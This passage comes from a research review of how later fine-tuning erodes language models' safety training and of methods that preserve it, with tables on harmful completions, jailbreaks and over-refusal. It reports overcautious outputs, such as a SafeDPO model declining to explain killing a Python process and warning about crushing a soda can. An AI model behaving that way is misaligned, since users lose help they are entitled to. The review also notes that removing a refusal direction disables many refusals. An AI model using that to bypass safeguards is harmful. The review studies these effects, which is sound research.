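| GLM-4 9B, code | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, code | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
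| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after training, but not all of them had lost a safety habit. Before training, Qwen neither completed nor refused 83% of the harmful web tasks, because it tried and failed or did something else. After training, it completed four times as many harmful tasks and also refused four times as many. (The percentages imply a test of 63 tasks, so refusals rose from two to eight.) Most of the extra harm in this case came from Qwen becoming better at using websites.

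Llama is a clearer example of eroded safety. Its refusals on web tasks fell by three quarters. On code tasks, it refused far fewer harmful tasks and completed many more of them, though it completed no more harmless tasks than before. Even there, the fall in refusals accounts for only about 13 points of the 23-point rise in harmful completions. The other 10 points came from harmful tasks that the agent would previously have failed.

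Both changes matter to someone deciding whether to release an agent, because a more capable agent does more damage when it accepts a bad request. But only the fall in refusals is evidence that later training overwrote the safety training.

The lost refusals fit the earlier evidence that safety depends heavily on how a response begins. Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the web test started with "I cannot". After training, it was much more likely to open with words that begin carrying out the task. When the team forced the trained agent to start every response with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task but also completed fewer than half as many harmless ones, so the fixed opening didn't restore its ability to tell the two apart. On code tasks, the same opening reduced the completion of harmful tasks only from 63% to 48%.

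### Agents trained to search

An agent can also become less safe without any training. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) gave chat models a search tool and then trained them with reinforcement learning to answer trivia and multi-step questions. The reward depended on correct answers, with a small penalty for bad formatting, and did not include safety. In the results below for Qwen 2.5 7B, the three harm columns show the percentage of responses that a judge model labelled unsafe.

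| System | Correct on TriviaQA | Harmful on StrongREJECT | Harmful on Redteaming Resistance | Harmful on WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, no search | 39.2% | 14.3% | 16.2% | 81.7% |
| With search, no training | 45.5% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 83.9% |
| With search, trained with PPO | 54.9% | 36.3% | 32.4% | 87.3% |
| With search, trained with GRPO | 54.7% | 20.0% | 23.0% | 78.8% |

Giving the model a search tool nearly doubled its harmful responses to StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, although its weights hadn't changed. A model may search for information that it would have refused to provide from memory, then summarise whatever it finds. Harmful responses were more common when the model searched, especially if its queries were unsafe. Training with PPO made it search more often.

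PPO increased harm further, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reduced it. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The two agents became about equally good at answering questions, so the gain in usefulness didn't require making the agent less safe.

It isn't clear why the algorithms had opposite effects. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO less stable, so they used a KL penalty five times as strong and added a term to stop selected tokens from losing probability. The stronger penalty could explain a smaller rise in harm, but not why the agent became safer than it was before training. The GRPO agent's safe responses also became less helpful, scoring 1.96 out of 4 on StrongREJECT, down from 2.19 before training, so it may have become more reluctant to engage with these requests.

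### Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

Developers now often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model solved a mathematics problem or wrote working code. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that this training preserves safety.

Their theory uses the same exponential formula as the additive theory of DPO. They suppose that a model first picks a path for its response, $r$, and that the path fixes both the chance of success, $g(r)$, and the chance that the response is safe, $s(r)$. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The average chance of a safe response therefore changes by

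$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(s(r),\, w(r)\big)}{\mathbb{E}[w(r)]}$$

where both the covariance and the mean are taken over the starting model. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. A mathematics checker might satisfy this condition, because it gives no reward for any response to a request for bomb instructions.

Like the additive theory, this result does not account for the weights a real model shares across prompts, so training the model to solve equations could still affect its refusals.

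Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for when success and safety are related, but it is loose at the settings they used. Their KL coefficient was 0.0001 for 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter model. With coefficients this small, the ideal policy gives almost only correct answers if each path either succeeds or fails. The bound is then about $\sqrt{1/p - 1}$, where $p$ is the fraction of the starting model's answers that are correct. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the bound is informative only if the starting model succeeds more than half the time.

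In the experiments, which are more informative, reinforcement learning lowered a 0-to-4 harmfulness score by 0.019 on average, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 0.828. But the comparison mixes different starting models and training data, and the supervised models were released by other groups. The table shows each model's share of harmful responses to 1,000 requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

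| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
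| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B, base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The mathematics base model improved most, but it was not very safe to begin with. Including it makes the average look better than the results for the safety-trained models, which are the relevant ones here. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model became noticeably more harmful on this test, which is by far the largest of the five, although its results on the four smaller tests hardly changed.

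Reinforcement learning still did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning when both began with that model. One plausible reason is that in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own responses, so it can improve at mathematics without copying another model's style. The supervised models learned from long worked solutions, which may have taught them to start reasoning about a request instead of refusing it. The experiment didn't use the same problems for both methods, so the comparison isn't matched.

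### Safety after each stage of a pipeline

Published pipelines involve larger training runs than most experiments, and a few report safety after every stage. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes an influential open recipe of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes models trained in the same three stages. Its Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while its Instruct models answer directly.

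| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (XSTest only) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | 89.5 | 90.0 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | 92.1 | 89.0 | 89.5 |

Each Olmo score is an average across six safety tests. The Instruct averages are calculated from the individual test scores with the formula the Olmo team used for the Think models.

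None of these averages fell by more than about three points in a single stage, and the Think models became slightly safer at each step. When the team continued reinforcement learning on the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The training had no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point, so on a simple account of forgetting, the score should have fallen. After the longer run, the model also answered fewer harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks (92.3%, down from 99.7%).

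The Instruct averages are more misleading because they combine tests of plain harmful requests, jailbreaks and over-refusal, whose scores moved in different directions. Each cell lists the scores after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and higher is better on every test.

| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful requests | 87.7 → 94.3 → 94.9 | 90.5 → 93.9 → 96.0 |
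| DoAnythingNow: a well-known jailbreak | 90.0 → 82.9 → 75.2 | 93.6 → 84.9 → 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak: disguised harmful requests refused | 80.9 → 72.5 → 69.1 | 83.5 → 51.5 → 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak: similar harmless requests answered | 88.1 → 96.4 → 98.0 | 86.9 → 99.6 → 98.8 |

After DPO, both models did better on HarmBench and refused fewer harmless requests, but they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks. The 32B model's refusals of disguised harmful requests fell by 32 points, one of the largest safety losses in any DPO stage described so far. Its overall safety average fell by only 3 points, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss.

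The way the team built its DPO pairs may explain this. For each prompt in the Think dataset, the preferred response came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B. Nobody ranked the responses by safety, even for the prompts in the safety category. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the 7B Instruct model's DPO stage used the same pool of prompts with reasoning turned off, plus multi-turn pairs and pairs ranked by a GPT model. With reasoning off, Qwen 3 32B refused only 26% of the disguised harmful requests and answered 99% of the similar harmless ones. DPO may have moved the Olmo models towards Qwen 3 32B's behaviour.

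That would be preference labels rewarding unsafe responses, not forgetting. But it doesn't explain why Qwen 3 32B also scored worse than the Olmo models on HarmBench, where DPO improved the Olmo models' scores.

### What the stages contained

These pipelines don't cleanly separate safety training from helpfulness training. The supervised fine-tuning data for the 7B Think model included about 90,000 safety examples, or 4% of the total, and its DPO data included 11,881 safety prompts out of 200,000, or 6%. The reinforcement learning data covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. However, some of the chat prompts came from the Tülu 3 data, which may include safety prompts. If it does, and the judge model gave high scores to sensible refusals, reinforcement learning could also have trained the models to refuse.

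The Instruct data also mixed safety and helpfulness objectives. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces part of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 10,957 supervised examples and 2,203 DPO pairs from CoCoNot, one of the safety sources. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that some DPO pairs for the earlier OLMo 2 1B reuse safety prompts from supervised fine-tuning, although no source in that DPO data carries a safety label, so labels can't always be used to find the safety data. As its title suggests, models trained the same way can also have different weaknesses, so a change between two stages may partly be due to chance.

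The order of the stages is another complication. The 7B Instruct model started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning, not from the pretrained model. After its own supervised stage, which removed the written reasoning and added new data, its safety score was 24 points higher than the Think model's. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore greatly improve the safety of an already trained model with the right data.

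Each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single pipeline can't separate the effect of a stage from what the model inherited. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) makes this point and compares five training sequences. One stops after supervised fine-tuning, one adds only DPO, one adds only reinforcement learning, and two add both, in opposite orders. The study concerns values, but the same design would work for safety.

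The Olmo team ran two experiments that came close to testing whether safety training survives later training. In one, it applied reinforcement learning to the 7B Think model with and without a DPO stage first. In the other, it removed the safety prompts from a DPO dataset for an Instruct model. The published results for both experiments cover general abilities such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not safety.

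### Why these losses can exceed those under sequential DPO

The loss function probably explains some of the difference. Another Olmo experiment is the best direct comparison, although it measured only general abilities. The team trained a development version of the 7B Think model on the preferred responses from its DPO dataset. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on ten benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO, which paired the same responses with worse ones, raised it to 72.9. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to copy a response's weaknesses as well as its strengths. DPO trains on the difference between two responses, which may leave more of the model's earlier behaviour intact.

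The evidence about the reference model is weaker. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning doesn't use one, and Ung and colleagues found more forgetting when the second stage used a higher learning rate. But the Olmo Think models became safer during reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Evidently, the direction in which the training data move a model matters as well as the distance.

The data probably matter at least as much as the loss. The agents that Hahm and colleagues studied learned from demonstrations of completed tasks, which taught them to act and gave them no practice at refusing. Helpfulness pairs that compare two compliant responses don't push a model towards complying in the same way. But DPO offers little protection when the labels favour unsafe responses, as they probably did in the Chatbot Arena data that Ivison and colleagues tested.

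The numbers are hard to compare because the studies define safety differently. The model that lost 47 points on BBQ had forgotten how to answer a kind of multiple-choice question. Qwen's 43-point rise in harmful web tasks came mostly from the agent becoming more competent. Neither change is comparable with a fall in refusals or with the careful tool use that Plaut measured.

A researcher could separate these explanations by training three copies of one safety-trained model on the same helpfulness data. The first would use DPO on the pairs, the second supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, and the third the same supervised loss plus a KL penalty. Testing all three on the same harmful and harmless requests, at several levels of helpfulness gained, would show how much of the extra loss of safety comes from the training method.

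## Methods that combine the objectives or protect earlier safety training

Developers can avoid much of the safety loss from sequential training, but the methods that cut harmful answers most also tend to make models refuse more harmless requests. Some methods train on both objectives at once, so no separate helpfulness stage can undo the safety training. Others average the weights of two trained models, or protect safety before or during later training. Of the methods below, only Lou and colleagues' was tested on DPO for safety followed by DPO for helpfulness, so most of the evidence is indirect.

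### Flipping the unsafe pairs

SafeDPO edits the preference pairs so that a single round of DPO teaches both objectives. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, set a stricter goal than Wachi and colleagues, who require only that a model's *average* safety stay above a threshold. In the ideal SafeDPO policy, no unsafe response has any probability at all:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \begin{cases} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ 0 & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

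To train towards this policy, a developer needs ordinary helpfulness pairs and a label saying whether each response is safe. There are three rules for preparing the pairs:

- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, flip the pair so that the safe response is preferred.
- If both responses are unsafe, discard the pair.

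The last rule removes pairs like the PKU-SafeRLHF example about breaking into a government database.

The method also adds a fixed margin $M$ to the loss whenever a safe response is paired with an unsafe one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_w - \beta\,\Delta_l - M\big)$$

With $M = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the values Kim and colleagues used, the push on such a pair starts at almost full strength, compared with half in ordinary DPO, and falls to half only after the log-probability gap has grown by 100. They prove that $M$ doesn't change the best policy. But that policy gives unsafe responses zero probability, which finite training can't reach, so $M$ still affects the model that training produces. Helpfulness fell when they ran the method with $M = 50$.

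The team trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness scores in the table come from a reward model and are scaled so that the starting model gets 0 and DPO on helpfulness gets 10. The XSTest columns show results for unsafe and safe prompts separately. SACPO is the public model that Wachi and colleagues trained for helpfulness and then safety.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless answers, PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless answers, XSTest | Over-refusal, XSTest |
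|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.0 | 38.6% | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs that prefer an unsafe response | 9.0 | 50.5% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on safety | 1.0 | 76.8% | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| SACPO | – | – | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 4.9 | 97.2% | 100% | 12.4% |

SafeDPO was much safer than plain DPO trained on either objective, and more helpful than plain DPO trained on safety alone. Flipping the pairs made a large difference. When the team removed those pairs instead and kept the same margin, only 62.1% of answers were harmless, although helpfulness was 8.8. Adding the margin to plain DPO trained on safety raised harmless answers from 76.8% to 93.9%, which closes most of the gap with SafeDPO.

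The results for filtering are more relevant to sequential training. The team used an older pair of scoring models to rate both the starting model and the trained models, and 45.3% of the starting model's answers were rated harmless. DPO on the helpfulness data lowered this to 36.0%, but DPO on the same data without the pairs that prefer an unsafe response raised it to 48.9%. So helpfulness training reduced safety only when some of its labels rewarded unsafe answers, as the additive theory predicts. A developer could filter a second-stage helpfulness dataset in the same way. The starting model wasn't very safe, though, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering would preserve a large safety gain.

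The SafeDPO model refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 6 for SACPO. When asked how to kill a Python process, it advised against doing so and suggested contacting an IT professional. It also warned that crushing an empty soda can might be dangerous. The comparison with SACPO isn't controlled, because Kim and colleagues used the released SACPO model instead of retraining it with their own settings.

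Human ratings show a larger loss of helpfulness than the automatic scores do. Five annotators judged answers to 100 test questions and were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. They rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 43.0% safe and 86.8% helpful for the starting model. The reward model had ranked SafeDPO above the starting model on helpfulness. GPT-4 had a similar bias. It gave a detailed answer about scams 1 or 2 out of 10 for helpfulness, and a refusal with some legal alternatives 8 to 10. Some of the loss in helpfulness is desirable, since a safe model shouldn't help with a harmful question.

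SafeDPO needs about as much computation as one ordinary DPO stage. Its main extra requirement is a safety label for every response, which many helpfulness datasets lack. The flipping rule could also help with agents, because it would produce comparisons between a careful agent and one that finished the job recklessly, which Plaut's combined-objective runs left out. But Kim and colleagues didn't train their model for helpfulness afterward, so its safety could still be easy to overwrite.

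### A derivation for the margin

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, arrive at nearly the same method by a different route. They subtract a penalty $C$ from the reward of any unsafe response. Let $s$ be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one, and let $p$ be the probability that annotators find $y_w$ more helpful than $y_l$. The best policy then satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} e^{-C(s_w - s_l)/\beta}$$

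The right-hand side multiplies the reference model's odds by a factor for helpfulness and a factor for safety. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, the safety factor makes an unsafe response about 22,000 times less likely relative to a safe one.

Training becomes density-ratio matching, in which the model's odds should match the odds implied by the labels. Each of the many ways to measure the mismatch gives a different loss. Logistic regression gives the SafeDPO loss, with $C$ as the margin. Kim and colleagues had added the margin mainly to strengthen training, and this derivation gives it a firmer justification.

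However, the derivation applies to the original helpfulness labels, before any flipping. Kim and colleagues tested that version with a margin of 10, and only 51.6% of answers were harmless, although the formula implies that unsafe answers should almost disappear. This is probably because the loss is close to zero from the start when the more helpful response is unsafe, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a very large $C$ makes training unstable. They therefore flip and discard pairs as SafeDPO does, and use a moderate $C$.

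Their preferred loss puts no upper limit on the weight of a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, whereas SafeDPO's weight can't exceed 1. Taken literally, their main settings would initially give such a pair more than $10^{15}$ times the weight of a pair of two safe responses. The results therefore probably depend a lot on the team's use of gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update.

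In tests on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion, BSO was safer and more helpful than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF. Each run took 20 to 45 minutes on one GPU. But the method was sensitive to its settings. On the Qwen model, safety dropped once $C$ reached 40, and safety and helpfulness both collapsed when the extra weighting was too strong. The comparison didn't include plain DPO. It also didn't test for over-refusal, so BSO may have the same problem with harmless prompts as SafeDPO. Like SafeDPO, BSO is a single training stage, and the team didn't test whether its safety survives a later stage.

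Multi-objective DPO and constrained DPO instead optimize a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. According to Wachi and colleagues, both need data on both objectives for the same responses, so they can't combine separately collected datasets. Multi-objective DPO also needs models of reward and safety, and constrained DPO requires repeated training to adjust the weight on safety. A weighted sum still leaves a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Kim and colleagues tested a related method, PeCAN, at three weights. The highest weight gave 90.6% harmless answers and a helpfulness score of 0.6, while the lowest gave 48.4% harmless answers and a helpfulness score of 5.4.

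### Averaging the weights of two models

A developer who trains in stages has to decide how strongly to train for safety, and each new attempt normally means another DPO run. P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO, avoids most of those runs. Wachi and colleagues first train a model for helpfulness, with weights $\theta_H$. They then train it for safety with a deliberately low beta, which gives a very cautious model with weights $\theta_{HS}$. Finally, they average the two:

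$$\theta = (1-q)\,\theta_H + q\,\theta_{HS} = \theta_H + q\,(\theta_{HS} - \theta_H)$$

Setting $q = 0$ gives the helpfulness-trained model and $q = 1$ the cautious one. Wachi and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

This should work because, if the safety stage changes the weights only slightly, log-probabilities change roughly in proportion to the change in weights. The merged model therefore gets about a fraction $q$ of the safety stage's effect. By the SACPO theorem, that is like running the safety stage with a beta $1/q$ times as high. The cautious model used a beta of 0.01, so an equal mix should behave roughly like a model trained at 0.02.

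P-SACPO did better than averaging a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained only for safety. That average weakens the effect of both kinds of training, whereas P-SACPO weakens only the effect of the safety stage. In Kim and colleagues' XSTest comparison, the released P-SACPO model gave 84.5% harmless answers and refused 1.2% of safe prompts, compared with 86.0% and 2.4% for SACPO. Each difference amounts to three prompts, so the two models perform about equally well on this test.

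Merging needs no new data and almost no computation beyond the two DPO stages, each of which took about an hour on eight GPUs. But it produces a model between two existing ones, so it won't reliably improve on the trade-off between them. Wachi and colleagues tested merging only when helpfulness training came first. If safety training came first, a developer could average the final model with the model from the safety stage. By the same reasoning, this would recover some safety but lose part of the helpfulness gain, much like running the second stage with a higher beta.

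### Replay and distillation during later training

A developer who runs a separate helpfulness stage can change that stage's loss function to protect safety. Lou and colleagues did this for DPO in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, and their model was safer than one trained with plain sequential DPO and no less helpful. This is the most direct evidence here that some of the loss of safety is avoidable.

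A more general approach is replay, which mixes examples from earlier training into later training. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separates two uses of replay. It can train the model to imitate good responses to the old prompts, or it can keep the model's predictions on those prompts close to its earlier ones, which is called distillation.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on three tasks in turn: completing code, summarizing German news and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. To these they added the same 500 replay examples every time, 350 of them harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless prompts, made to look harmful, with helpful answers. The loss was

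$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}$ is the supervised loss on the replayed responses. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$ is the squared difference between the model's raw token scores and those of the original model. Supervised replay sets $b = 1$ and $a = 0$, distillation does the reverse, and the combined method sets both to 1.

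These are the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. "Harmful" is the attack success rate on 240 HarmBench requests. OR-Bench-hard and XSTest both measure over-refusal, but OR-Bench-hard is much harder.

| Later training | Mistral: harmful | Mistral: OR-Bench-hard | Mistral: XSTest | Llama: harmful | Llama: OR-Bench-hard | Llama: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
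| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
| Supervised replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Training on the tasks alone made both models more harmful, but it also made them refuse fewer harmless requests. Llama's over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell from 72.4% to 11.1%. The models became more compliant in general, so a developer who wants only fewer refusals of harmless requests needs a method that distinguishes them from harmful ones.

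Supervised replay is better described as further safety training than as protection for earlier safety training. On Mistral, it cut the attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Each replay example appeared nine times, in three passes over each of three tasks, and 70% of the examples taught the model to refuse.

Distillation kept both models close to their original behavior. On Mistral, the attack success rate fell by 5.4 points relative to the original model and over-refusal rose by 5.1. On Llama, distillation prevented almost all of the increase in harmful answers. But distillation also preserves the original model's faults. Distilled Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and distilled Llama still refused three quarters of the difficult harmless ones.

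Combining the two reduced over-refusal compared with supervised replay alone, but led to some extra harmful answers on Mistral. In two task orders on Mistral, splitting the replay examples equally between harmful and harmless prompts lowered over-refusal by 11 and 15 points but raised the attack success rate by about 6 and 1 points, so the best ratio is an open question.

None of the replay methods noticeably hurt performance on the new tasks. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four types of training. A developer who checked only the new task and the attack success rate would therefore have thought supervised replay had almost no downside.

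The order of the later tasks also affected the damage. Across all six orders, task-only training left Llama with an attack success rate between 19.6% and 52.1%. The rate rose to only 10.4% after training on science questions first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A dataset that seems harmless to a freshly safety-trained model may be riskier after other training. With the combined method, the rate was at most 2.1% in every order.

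These later stages were all supervised tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well replay would work during DPO for helpfulness. Distillation is more promising because using it on a few hundred safety prompts would directly penalize drift on harmful requests, which the DPO loss on helpfulness pairs doesn't do. If the model had just been through effective safety training, the developer would also want to preserve its behaviour. The method requires only 500 stored examples, saved outputs from the original model and about 10% more training steps.

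Ruellan and Benavides-Prado build on *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), which tested a single later task. They report that distillation-based replay in that study reduced harmful answers and kept the new task's performance, but increased over-refusal compared with ordinary fine-tuning. This comparison can overstate how much protection increases over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning often lowers over-refusal, so a method that preserved the original model's behavior would appear to raise it.

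The same caution applies to SafeLoRA, which corrects the weights after training by projecting some LoRA updates onto directions associated with safety. On Llama, it partly restored the original behaviour, lowering the attack success rate from 38.3% to 20.3% but raising over-refusal from 11.1% to 43.7%, still well below the original 72.4%. On Mistral, the same setting didn't help, although a stricter one brought the attack success rate close to the original level in a single task order.

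### The refusal direction after replay

A low-compute way to measure safety from a model's internal state would help developers monitor later training. One candidate is the refusal direction, which separates harmful prompts from harmless ones within that state. Researchers compute it by subtracting the average internal state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts. Many models stop refusing when researchers remove this direction from the internal state during text generation.

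Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction rotated during later training by computing the cosine between the new direction and the original. They also removed each trained model's own direction and recorded what share of its refusals disappeared.

| Training | Mistral: cosine with original | Mistral: refusals removed | Llama: cosine with original | Llama: refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
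| None (original model) | 1.000 | 42% | 1.000 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.737 | −29% | 0.891 | 65% |
| Supervised replay | 0.718 | 19% | 0.827 | 6% |
| Distillation | 0.976 | 32% | 0.995 | 71% |
| Both | 0.960 | 30% | 0.992 | 54% |

The rotation doesn't indicate how safe a model is. On Mistral, the direction moved about equally far under task-only training and supervised replay, yet the first produced the most harmful model and the second the safest. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly while leaving most of the harmful answers in place. (The negative figure means that refusals increased after removal, but that model refused only 15% of the test prompts to begin with.)

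After supervised replay, the Llama model refused every harmful prompt in this test, but removing its refusal direction eliminated only 6% of those refusals. Its refusals may now rely on a different direction or layer, but the test used one layer and 60 prompts, so it can't settle which. Either way, a developer can't confirm that safety has survived by checking that the old refusal direction is still there.

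### Making safety harder to lose

Replay and distillation work only if whoever trains the model later chooses to use them. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore change the first stage of training. Their method, fine-tuning robust policy optimization (FRPO), looks for a model whose reward stays high even after the worst change that moderate fine-tuning could make:

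$$\max_\pi \;\min_{Q:\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,\pi)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[r(x,y)]$$

Here $Q$ is the model after later training, and $\rho$ limits how far it can move from $\pi$ on average. The full objective also includes the usual penalty for leaving the reference model. Searching over every possible $Q$ would be hopeless, but the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst $Q$ shifts probability towards the low-reward responses that $\pi$ already gives. With a setting $\tau$ in place of $\rho$, the developer can instead maximize

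$$-\tau \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\tau}\big]$$

Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8. Another earns 1 on 90% of its responses and −1 on the rest, which also averages 0.8. The two models score equally under ordinary RLHF. At $\tau = 0.5$, the FRPO objective is 0.8 for the first model and about 0.08 for the second, because later training could easily make the second model's occasional bad responses more common.

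The theory assumes that later training stays within a limited distance of the safety-trained model. To check this, Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Mistral and Qwen models of up to 32 billion parameters for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics with a wide range of settings. Most runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token, roughly the point at which helpfulness began to collapse. Safety fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions, but larger models lost less. The smaller loss in larger models agrees with the evidence on forgetting that Bai and colleagues cite, but not with the faster initial drop that Ji and colleagues found in larger models.

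Sabbaghi and colleagues report that FRPO substantially reduced the loss of safety across several models, whether the later training was supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, without hurting performance on the new task. FRPO also helped preserve mathematical ability. After later training on code, a mathematics model trained with FRPO was 22% more accurate on the MATH benchmark than one trained with GRPO, the algorithm that FRPO modifies.

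FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, but it needs a reward for each of the model's own responses, and much of DPO's appeal is that it doesn't. Neither stage in these experiments used DPO, so the results don't show how well FRPO would preserve safety during later training on helpfulness pairs. If the reward scored only safety, the model could most easily avoid low-reward responses by refusing anything doubtful, so a developer would also need to reward helpful answers to harmless requests to prevent over-refusal.
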